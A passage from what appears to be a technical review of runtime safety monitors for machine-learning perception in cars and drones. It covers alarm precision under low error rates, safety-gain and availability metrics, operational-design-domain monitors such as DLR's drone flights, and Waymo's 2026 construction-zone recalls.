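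Developers can instead tune the threshold on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. When the researchers did this for ODIN, it missed only 17% of the house numbers but also rejected 19.6% of the ordinary photographs. They call the threshold a safety-critical design choice and recommend using one threshold for all the test collections, as a deployed system would.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that act over time and also measures how long each takes to raise the alarm. For the harder anomalies, the detector with the best AUROC did not necessarily have the fewest false alarms or the shortest delay, so a designer has to decide which of these measures matters most.

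### What an alarm means when errors are rare

Recall and the false-alarm rate can stay the same while the meaning of an alarm changes completely. If $r$ is the recall, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of bad inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

For the monitor above, with a recall of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives:

| Share of wrong outputs | Share of alarms that are right |
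|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 18% | 62% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

This monitor would thus look trustworthy on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad inputs, but on a model that is wrong once in a hundred images, 93% of its alarms would be false. Even if the monitor caught every error, only 17% of its alarms would be right. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson, who warned in 2000 that software for detecting computer intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate because intrusions are rare. The share of false alarms rises as the model gets more accurate, because the monitor has fewer errors to find.

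A camera taking ten images a second produces 1,200 during a two-minute approach, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 60 false alarms per landing. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this slows the reaction. The requirement helps less when false alarms come in clusters, as they would in a bank of harmless haze.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

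The measures described so far treat all mistakes of the same kind as equally important. If a sign-reading network misreads a speed limit of 30 as 20, that counts as one error, the same as misreading a stop sign as a limit of 30. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) instead compares what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor.

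They give each state of the system and its surroundings a *safety reward*, which is low for a collision, and a *mission reward*, which is high when the system makes progress. Adding up the rewards from the next moment to the end of the episode gives a safety return $R^S$ and a mission return $R^M$. Let $f$ be the model alone, $(f,m)$ the model with its monitor, and $f^*$ a model that is always right. Averaged over all the inputs expected in operation, the three measures are:

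$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\right]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\right]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\right]$$

When the first two are added together, the return of the monitored system cancels out:

$$\text{safety gain} + \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_f\right]$$

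The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model, which does not depend on the monitor. Two monitors tested on the same model and data must therefore have the same total, and readers can use this to check published results. The safety gain is negative when the residual hazard is greater than the original hazard, which means the monitor has made the system more dangerous.

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, because that would require a perfect simulation of the system and its surroundings, and the correct answer for every input. Researchers estimate them on a labelled dataset with simplified returns. The simplest choice is a safety return of 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, with a mission return of 0 when it rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. The three measures then become counts divided by the number of inputs, $n$:

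$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{errors missed}}{n}, \qquad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}$$

Dario and colleagues use these counts in their runway experiment. In the 1,000-image example, the safety gain is 0.066, the residual hazard is 0.114 and the availability cost is 0.041. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, 0.180. The recall is the safety gain divided by that error rate, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs.

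In this form, the measures add little information beyond recall and the false-alarm rate, and they again weight every error equally. Their advantage is that an engineer can replace the simple returns with ones taken from a hazard analysis. Guerin and colleagues tested how much the choice of returns matters by scoring monitors in two ways in each of three experiments.

### Three experiments, each scored twice

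The table leaves out the first experiment's brightness scoring, which is described below. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the safety gain by the total hazard.

| Experiment and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder monitor, by model errors | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier-feature monitor, by model errors | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% |
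| Pedestrian, by errors per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrian, by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone landing, by candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not scored | 80% |
| Drone landing, by the zone chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not scored | 34% |

The researchers trained a small classifier that labelled 79% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly, then changed their lighting to create difficult inputs. One monitor learned what the classifier's third-layer features normally look like, and the other learned the same for the features of a separate autoencoder. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to reject 30% of the training images.

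When the monitors were scored by the classifier's errors, the autoencoder monitor had both the higher safety gain and the higher availability cost. It rejected nearly half of the images, including 45% of those the classifier got right. The researchers attribute the high availability cost to the autoencoder having no information about the classifier's predictions. But the classifier-feature monitor was no better at separating wrong outputs from correct ones. It rejected 23% of each, the same result as rejecting outputs at random.

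When the researchers scored the monitors by whether they rejected images with altered brightness, the autoencoder monitor's safety gain was much higher than the other monitor's. Under this scoring, rejecting a brightened photograph counted as a success even if the classifier had read it correctly, and rejecting an ordinary photograph counted as a false alarm even if the classifier had misread it. The autoencoder monitor probably did better because an autoencoder has to preserve brightness to reconstruct an image, while a classifier can often name the object without that information. This scoring also relies on the classifier being right about ordinary photographs, but it misread 21% of them.

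In a scene in the CARLA driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A braking system stops the car if the detected pedestrian overlaps a danger zone in the image. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detections appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The scene ran 53 times, for 220 frames each time, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

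Scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. It prevented only half of the accidents, though, and the car lost 80% of its availability, mainly because a single alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. A false alarm in frame 20 counts as one frame in frame-by-frame scoring but about 200 when the whole run is scored. The safety figures differ because many detection errors never lead to a collision, and an alarm prevents a collision only if it comes in time.

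The accident figures correspond to preventing about four of eight collisions, which is a small sample. The simulation was also unrealistic. The car stopped instantly, which overstates the monitor's safety gain, but it never resumed driving after a false alarm, which exaggerates how much false alarms disrupt driving.

In one test, a drone that has lost its position has to make an emergency landing. It photographs the ground, and a network labels each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The software then proposes circular landing zones free of roads and buildings. The monitor checks each zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 original images and five disturbed versions of each, 420 in total. Availability was not scored, because an emergency landing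 has no mission except to protect people.

The fall in safety gain from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference, because the two scorings have different totals. The candidate-zone figures add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe zones alone. It is fairer to compare the share of the hazard that the monitor removed, which was 80% when candidate zones were scored separately and 34% under the other scoring. The remaining gap comes from false alarms. Scoring each candidate separately does not penalize the monitor for rejecting a safe zone, but in flight that rejection may leave only a worse zone or a parachute descent onto a road. This made the safety gain negative on some images.

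### Risk against coverage

Research on *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer, uses two measures. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. In the 1,000-image example, coverage is 89.3%, and selective risk is 114 out of 893, or 12.8%, compared with 18% for the model alone. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and usually also reduces risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the *risk–coverage curve* by sorting the test inputs from most to least trusted and recalculating the risk as each is added. The area under the curve is the average of those risks.

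Such a curve can give a less favourable picture of a monitor than its AUROC does. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from a car's cameras. The monitor's AUROC was 0.825. After it rejected the 20% of frames it rated riskiest, 32.9% of the remaining maps still had an average error of more than half a metre. Rejecting 40% of the frames reduced this to 23.5%.

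Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to ranking methods by the area under this curve because it gives too much weight to confident errors. If the most trusted of 1,000 outputs is wrong and the next two are right, the selective risk is 100% after the first output, 50% after the second and 33% after the third. That error adds almost eleven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place. On CIFAR-10, a few confident errors gave one method a worse area than a rival that had a less accurate classifier and ranked errors less well. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

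Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with *generalized risk*, the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in 500th place. The change altered the three best methods, out of 13, on five of six datasets. For a model with accuracy $A$, the area under the new curve is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,A\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2$$

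where AUROC measures how well the scores separate wrong outputs from correct ones. For the example model, with $A = 0.82$, random scores give 0.09 and perfect scores give 0.016. The measure therefore rewards a better model as well as a better monitor, whereas AUROC rewards only the monitor.

Generalized risk equals residual hazard when every error counts equally. The two approaches are then interchangeable, because anyone who knows the model's error rate can calculate safety gain and availability cost from risk and coverage. They differ when the score includes the consequences of errors and rejections. Selective prediction can give more weight to a dangerous wrong output, but Guerin and colleagues point out that it cannot account for the danger of rejecting a correct one, as the drone's monitor did.

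### Scoring by severity and in closed loop

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to a detector that sometimes misses objects in street photographs. They scored each monitor on all misses, then only on hazardous ones, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. Three of their monitors were a random one, a standard statistical classifier called naive Bayes, and their own design, which learns readable rules about conditions such as weather and contrast:

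| Monitor | Misses scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Random | Hazardous | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | All | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Naive Bayes | Hazardous | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.391 |
| Readable rules | All | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Readable rules | Hazardous | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.032 |

The naive Bayes monitor rejected 39% of the images under both scorings. Its safety gain fell almost to zero because few misses were hazardous, and its availability cost nearly doubled because rejecting a harmless miss now counted as a false alarm. It caught 38% of the hazardous misses, about the same share as rejecting 39% of the images at random would catch.

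Salvi and colleagues conclude that their own monitor protects the system without reducing availability. Their results support the claim about availability but not the one about protection, since the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. The totals also fail the check described above, that safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor. Under the first scoring, this sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

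Severity can be a matter of degree. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights each error by the effort, such as braking, needed to avoid a collision. It separates false detections, which cause needless braking, from missed objects, which require harder braking once the car detects them. These weights can be computed from recorded data, but a recording cannot show how the car would have responded.

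In a *closed-loop* test, usually run in a simulator, the car's actions affect what its camera records next. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and others in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Closed-loop studies also change what counts as a correct alarm. *EvoEye* (2026) labels a frame unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds, and reports precision and recall for single frames and for whole scenarios. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) judges a monitor by how well it predicts that the whole system will violate a safety requirement, whether or not the learned component made an error.

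A test of detection alone also credits a monitor for correct alarms that have no effect. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. One monitor requested braking early enough for the driving software to consider it, but the software kept its original plan, which had a higher score, and the car hit the animals.

A monitor's score also depends on which runs are counted. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) calculates recall only over collisions that an ideal braking system could have avoided, since no monitor can prevent the rest. In tests where a vehicle ahead braked, its monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The false-alarm rate in those tests was 22%, but it was calculated from only 18 runs in which braking was unnecessary. In tests with crossing traffic, which included 71,497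 such runs, the rate was 1.1%.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) measures availability by whether the car finishes its route and how long it takes, and it also counts collisions. These measures are closer to what a passenger would notice than a count of rejected frames. Collisions are often too rare to rank designs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared five ways of running a car's object detector over 465 simulated drives each, and each had between two and eight drives with a preventable collision. The study therefore also counted how often the car failed to brake when it should have and how often it braked hard for no reason.

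## Monitors that check operating conditions

An ODD monitor checks whether a learned component is working under the conditions its developers designed it for. It is the most similar of the three kinds to the factory robot's braking rule, because it usually compares a few measurements with written limits. It can only be as good as those limits, and it needs a sensor for every condition they cover.

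### How engineers write an ODD

The most widely used definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. The definition covers restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues turn such a description into rules a computer can check. Their model of a drone and its surroundings follows ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODDs of road vehicles. The model is a tree with branches for the environment, for fixed things such as landing pads and buildings, and for moving things, including the drone itself. Each branch ends in parameters with permitted ranges. Some parameters, such as rainfall, are divided into categories, from none to a cloudburst, each defined by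 numerical properties.

The simplest ODD gives every parameter its own range. EASA's definition, which Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) quote in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. Speed and altitude show why this matters for a drone with a camera that points straight down. If the shutter stays open for a time $t$ while the drone flies at speed $v$ and height $h$, the image smears by

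$$b = \frac{f\,v\,t}{h}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose that a detector can just tolerate the blur at 10 metres per second from a height of 50 metres. At 20 metres, the drone produces the same blur at only 4 metres per second. An engineer could write this dependency as $v \le 0.2h$, with speed in metres per second and height in metres. Two independent ranges, 20 to 50 metres and 0 to 10 metres per second, would allow two and a half times as much blur at the lowest height as at the highest. A landing aircraft needs a similar dependency, because its permitted sideways offset shrinks as it nears the runway, and the ODD monitor in the runway experiment therefore checks a cone.

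EASA's definition also includes the distribution of values within each range. If the permitted height is 20 to 50 metres but nearly all the training images were taken at 40 metres, a drone at 22 metres is within the limits even though its detector was trained on few images from near that height. A monitor that checks only the limits cannot detect this gap in the training data.

### The aircraft's limits and the model's limits

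EASA uses the term *operational domain* for the conditions under which the whole system should work, and reserves ODD for the learned component. The 2025 study, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses a small drone to stand in for an air taxi. A network looks for people on the landing site, and the aircraft must not land if it finds any. The two sets of limits differ considerably:

| Condition | Operational domain of the drone | ODD of the person detector |
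|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping areas of the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

The researchers set the narrower limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. At greater heights, a person covers too few pixels, while speed blurs the image and tilt changes the camera's viewing angle. The geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, keeps the camera over plain airfield and away from trees, streets and houses.

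The drone may therefore fly at 80 metres, but nobody should rely on its person detector there. The lower limit is harder to handle because every landing passes through the last 20 metres, where the detector is again outside its ODD. The system has to finish checking the landing site before it descends that far, and it needs another safeguard in case someone walks onto the site afterwards.

These limits all apply to *system variables*, such as speed and position, which can be measured independently of the camera but describe the image only indirectly. Engineers can also set limits on *image properties*, such as brightness. The DLR team put its image checks in a separate OOD monitor, although some of them are fixed limits that could count as part of the ODD under the 2026 framework.

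### One frame through the drone's monitor

A computer on the drone runs YOLOv7-tiny, a compact object detector that draws a box around each person it finds in a frame. The computer processes up to 15 frames a second. A flight controller sends the drone's position, speed and attitude to the ODD monitor, which runs on the same computer.

Satellite navigation gives the drone's height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, but the size of a person in the image depends on the drone's height above the ground. The monitor therefore looks up the terrain elevation at the drone's position on a stored map and subtracts it from the satellite height.

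The four geofenced areas correspond to different stages of the mission, so the monitor can follow the drone from one stage to the next. The researchers also surrounded the planned route with a virtual tube and started a timer at each waypoint. In the flight described, the drone stayed inside the tube until the last waypoint but took too long to reach the fourth. The timer checks that the mission is going to plan. This is a condition for the whole aircraft rather than for the network, because a delay does not make an image harder to read.

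A final piece of software, the safety switch, treats the detections as trustworthy only if neither the ODD monitor nor the OOD monitor has flagged a problem. It adds the boxes and warnings to the video for an operator on the ground. The researchers' design for the pilot has a warning light that comes on when the monitor rejects a frame, and a counter of frames rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can then decide whether to abort.

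The monitor had no connection to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether it could detect violations but not whether the aircraft would respond safely. Torens and colleagues also did not run the detector and monitor on independent hardware, which certification would require. If both run on the same computer, a computer crash could stop them both.

### From a limit to a rule

The altitude, speed and angle checks run in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of measurements. An RTLola specification declares the incoming measurements and then lists *triggers*, the conditions that raise an alarm. This is a version of the altitude rules with shortened messages:

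```
input alt: Float64
trigger alt < 200.0 "too low"
trigger alt < 205.0 "near lower limit"
trigger alt > 225.0 "near upper limit"
trigger alt > 230.0 "too high"
```

The first line declares a decimal number called `alt`, and RTLola tests the four conditions whenever a new altitude arrives. The inner limits give an early warning. A limit that depends on another input can be written the same way. If the monitor also received speed and height, the blur rule would be `trigger speed > 0.2 * height`.

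An engineer doesn't have to write these lines by hand. In the translation method of Torens and colleagues, the engineer enters the ranges in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A script then turns each limit into a trigger. Someone still has to manually connect each abstract parameter to the right number in the aircraft's logs.

An altitude monitor can raise false alarms if its triggers and the log use different reference points or units. The ODD specifies 20 to 50 metres above the ground, with warnings at 25 and 45 metres, but the log records altitude above sea level, in millimetres. The triggers therefore include an offset of 180 metres. Without a unit conversion, the log would show a drone flying safely at 40 metres as 220,000, which would set off the upper alarm continuously. The researchers suggest that the monitor could instead treat the first altitude in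 the log as zero, but this works only if the recording starts at ground level and the ground is flat.

One of the two log files the team used contains the drone's attitude *setpoints*, the angles that the autopilot commands. A gust of wind may tilt the drone further than commanded, so a rule based on setpoints could miss a real violation. This mistake would be harder to spot than the wrong unit because the numbers would look reasonable.

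The researchers ran the rules on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737. In the simulation, they deliberately broke the limits by changing the autopilot's target speed, altitude, pitch or heading, and the monitor reported the violations. If the measurements and their mapping are right, a rule like this is guaranteed to raise an alarm whenever a value crosses the limit. It does not guarantee that the network works inside the limits or that the limits are set correctly.

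### What the test flights showed

The DLR team made twelve flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On six of the flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit of the detector's ODD, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers chose 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They used the same overlap measure as the runway study, but counted a detection as correct if the overlap was at least 50%, rather than 70%.

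| Images | Precision of the detector | Recall of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half of the mannequins across all the images, but only about one in eight inside the operational design domain (ODD). These figures measure the detector's performance, not the monitor's.

The detector clearly performs much better inside its ODD, so the limits exclude conditions that impair its performance. However, the size of the improvement depends on the test, because half of the flights broke a limit on purpose. In normal operation, where violations should be rare, removing them would change the average much less. Calculating the safety gain or the loss of availability would also require two counts that the figures don't include: how many frames the monitor rejected, and how many of those the detector had read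 correctly.

The flights also don't show that the limits are in the best places. The planned altitudes included 40 and 80 metres but nothing in between, so the detector might work well up to 70 metres or begin to fail at 45. The planned speeds were 5 and 15 metres per second, on either side of the limit of 10. The comparison applies all the limits together, so it can't show which matter most.

The mannequins missed inside the ODD matter more for safety, because the aircraft could land on a person it missed, whereas a false detection would normally cause only an aborted landing. A monitor that checks altitude, speed and angle would not flag these misses, because all the conditions are satisfied. The drone could hover and examine the site in many frames, which would help if its misses were independent. But the detector may miss a person in every frame if their clothing blends into the concrete.

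For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the altitude, speed and angle limits, but the images were blurred. Counting the edges in each image distinguished the blurred frames from the others, but that check is part of the OOD monitor.

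### Learning the boundary from failures

DLR's engineers could name the conditions that affect their detector, but for many networks nobody knows all the relevant conditions or where the limits should be. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) start instead from a requirement on the whole system, which is usually easier to state. They then use simulation to learn when the system will violate that requirement.

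Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line using a camera on the wing. A controller steers by this estimate. The aircraft must get within 2.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The monitor learns as follows:

1. Engineers write a program that describes the possible scenes and how likely they are. In this case, the time ranges from 6 am to 6 pm, it rains in a third of the scenes, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centre line.
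2. Software draws scenes from this description, runs the complete system in a flight simulator, and records whether the aircraft meets the requirement.
3. The software removes everything that the real aircraft could not reliably measure in operation and cuts the rest into short windows.
4. It labels each window according to what happened afterwards. A window counts as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting after a gap of 5 steps that gives the system time to react.
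5. A learning algorithm fits a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, to the labelled windows. The researchers weighted the mistakes so that it would prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

With data from 500 simulations, the first monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer alarms in very cloudy weather, when there was no shadow. The algorithm was given no information about shadows, but it identified the times and weather that produce them.

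The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, usually near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where dark skid marks covered the centre line. The first monitor's only inputs were the weather, the time and the starting position, so it could not detect the skid marks. For a second monitor, the researchers added skid marks to the inputs and used a window of 10 steps. This monitor learned to switch to a backup controller after the aircraft had spent 10 steps on a long stretch of skid marks, and to switch back once the aircraft had left it. The backup imitated a human pilot and kept the simulated aircraft near the centre line. A real aircraft would also need a reliable way to detect skid marks, preferably one that does not rely on the camera, because the marks interfere with its view of the centre line.

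Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, apply the idea to automated driving. Their monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD, and they improve it using *counterexamples*, cases in which its prediction was wrong. They define an ODD as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system, rather than as a specification that engineers write before training. A boundary learned from failures is closer to those of the failure predictors that are hard to classify in the 2026 framework.

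Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, sets out the formal definition behind this work. Let $\tau$ be a complete history of the system, $\text{obs}(\tau)$ the part that the monitor can observe, and $\varphi$ the set of histories that satisfy the safety requirement. An observed sequence $\sigma$ is inside the ODD if

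$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ with } \text{obs}(\tau)=\sigma,\quad \tau\tau' \in \varphi \text{ for every continuation } \tau' \text{ of } d \text{ steps.}$$

In words, every history that looks like $\sigma$ to the monitor must remain safe for the next $d$ steps. The first monitor could not distinguish a clean runway from one with skid marks in the same weather, so under the strict definition it would have to reject both, even though the network handled one of them well. The decision tree instead chose whichever answer led to the fewest weighted mistakes, and missed some dangerous runs. An extra sensor can improve both safety and availability by separating cases that would otherwise look alike.

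The guarantee for a learned monitor is statistical. Theory can show that, given enough training examples, the monitor $M$ is *probably approximately correct*, which in a common form means

$$\Pr\left[\text{err}(M) \le \text{err}(M^*) + \varepsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the error rate on scenes drawn from the same source as the training scenes, $M^*$ is the best monitor of the same form, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers chosen in advance. The best decision tree may still be a poor monitor if it lacks an important input. The guarantee also fails to carry over if real runways differ from the simulated ones.

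Even checking a finished monitor takes a lot of data. For an error rate measured on $n$ independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 500 fresh runs and 95% confidence, that is about 6 percentage points. Because this margin holds for any error rate, it is wider than necessary when errors are rare. If the monitor was wrong in 5 of the 500 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 0.3% to 2.3%.

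Cluitmans tested decision trees as monitors in three simulated scenarios in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. In simple scenarios, the monitor prevented nearly all collisions with a stable rate of alarms. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted their training data and raised alarms far more often than collisions would have justified. Engineers can read decision trees easily, but these results suggest the trees may be too simple for busy traffic.

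### Readable rules from a detector's mistakes

Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy-rule monitor also learns from failures, but it uses street photographs and produces a written ODD. For each photograph, the researchers noted eight conditions, including the weather, road type, time of day and image brightness, and whether the object detector YOLOv5 had missed anything.

The algorithm groups similar conditions around a typical example, or prototype, $p$. A new set of conditions $o$ belongs to the group to the degree

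$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o-p \rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the group is spread. The degree is 1 at the prototype and falls gradually with distance, which is why such rules are called fuzzy. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable. Training on 6,127 photographs produced ten groups, and the rules marked two of them as unreliable.

The researchers turned the reliable groups into an ODD in the ISO 34503 format. The ODD includes clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day. Two conditional exclusions cover the unreliable groups, and one of these excludes clear nights on city streets when visibility is poor. Engineers can read and argue about this ODD, unlike the weights of a neural network.

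Each of its exclusions lists the exact brightness, contrast and clearness of one prototype, for example a brightness of 18.167, but gives no range around these values, so a monitor that followed the text literally would almost never find a match. The researchers acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its group badly. They also assume that a separate monitor detects exits from the ODD, as the standard's default format requires, but they did not build one.

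Their statistical evidence is weak too. They estimate that inside the derived ODD, the detector misses a stopped car ahead in up to 23% of frames, including a margin for sampling error. Assuming that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and hits every one that the detector misses, they calculate 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at their rate of 10 frames a second. The true figure should be far lower, since a crash in their scenario requires 14 missed frames in a row. If misses were independent, a run of 14 would have a probability of about one in a billion, but consecutive frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the car is safe within this ODD. The fuzzy monitor also caught none of the hazardous misses in the test reported above.

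### Conditions that are unmeasured, unwritten or noticed too late

An ODD can include conditions that the vehicle's sensors cannot detect. For example, Torens and colleagues note that an ODD may distinguish cobblestones from concrete when the car's sensors cannot. "Urban environment" and "cloudy" are similarly hard to measure. Engineers can define such terms through simpler measurements, such as droplet size and rainfall rate for light rain. They can also use weather reports from outside the vehicle, although these may be out of date or describe a different place.

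If the vehicle has no suitable sensor, or the sensor fails, the monitor cannot determine whether a condition holds. The researchers conclude that the learned component is then not safe to use. A cautious monitor must therefore treat the vehicle as outside the ODD whenever it cannot check a condition, so each condition added to the ODD creates another way for a sensor fault to interrupt the service.

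The specification can also omit a condition that matters, as the skid marks showed. Simulation can reveal a missing condition only if someone has included it in the simulated world. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews in which practitioners said it was difficult to find suitable conditions to check. Four of them could treat the model only as a black box, so they had no insight into how it fails and no basis for deciding what to monitor. Interviewees also advised against relying on monitors alone for safety.

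Finally, the alarm can come too late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If its monitor detects a closed lane from 50 metres away, the alarm is correct but cannot prevent the car from entering the lane. Cluitmans therefore counted late alarms separately and measured how many runs ended in a violation despite the monitor. Predicting further ahead gives the car more time to respond, but is harder to do.

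### Road-vehicle rules and Waymo's freeway closures

European Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, react when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. Manufacturers must set measurable limits for the ODD. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a driver must be ready to take over. It requires the system to recognise every situation that calls for a handover. Before a planned event, such as the end of a permitted road, the system must alert the driver early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, it must alert the driver as soon as it detects the event, so the time available to take over depends on how early that is.

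Roadworks often fall into the unplanned category, and they repeatedly caused problems for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in 2026. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, dates the first incident to 11 April. Five more followed in Phoenix on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

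According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars may have entered the zones because the software failed to recognise them or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A separate monitor that recognised roadworks could help with the first cause. With the second, the car might already have the necessary information and still make the wrong decision, so another detector would help only if its alarm could overrule that decision.

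Waymo later resumed freeway service. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November. According to The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the remedy was still in development, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

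Flooding caused a similar problem. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it away. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the car was empty.

These accounts do not establish whether Waymo's ODD excluded construction zones or flooded roads. If the ODD excluded them, the cars failed to detect that they were leaving it. Otherwise, the cars made errors inside the ODD, and a monitor that checked only the written conditions would not have raised an alarm.

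Before it lifts its freeway ban on Waymo's robotaxis, the California DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A monitor can check for freeways much more easily than for construction zones. A map shows when the car is about to join a freeway, but the car has to recognise a closed lane from cones and signs that workers may have put out an hour earlier.

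## Monitors that judge the input against the training data

An ODD monitor can check only the conditions that someone wrote down, so the one on the German Aerospace Center's drone could not detect the blur when the team taped over the camera lens. An OOD monitor instead compares each new image with the training images. The simplest designs reduce each image to a few numbers, while the most elaborate run a second network far larger than the model they monitor.

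### Four numbers per image

Torens and colleagues asked experts on machine perception which properties of an image to watch and settled on four, each running from 0 to 1:

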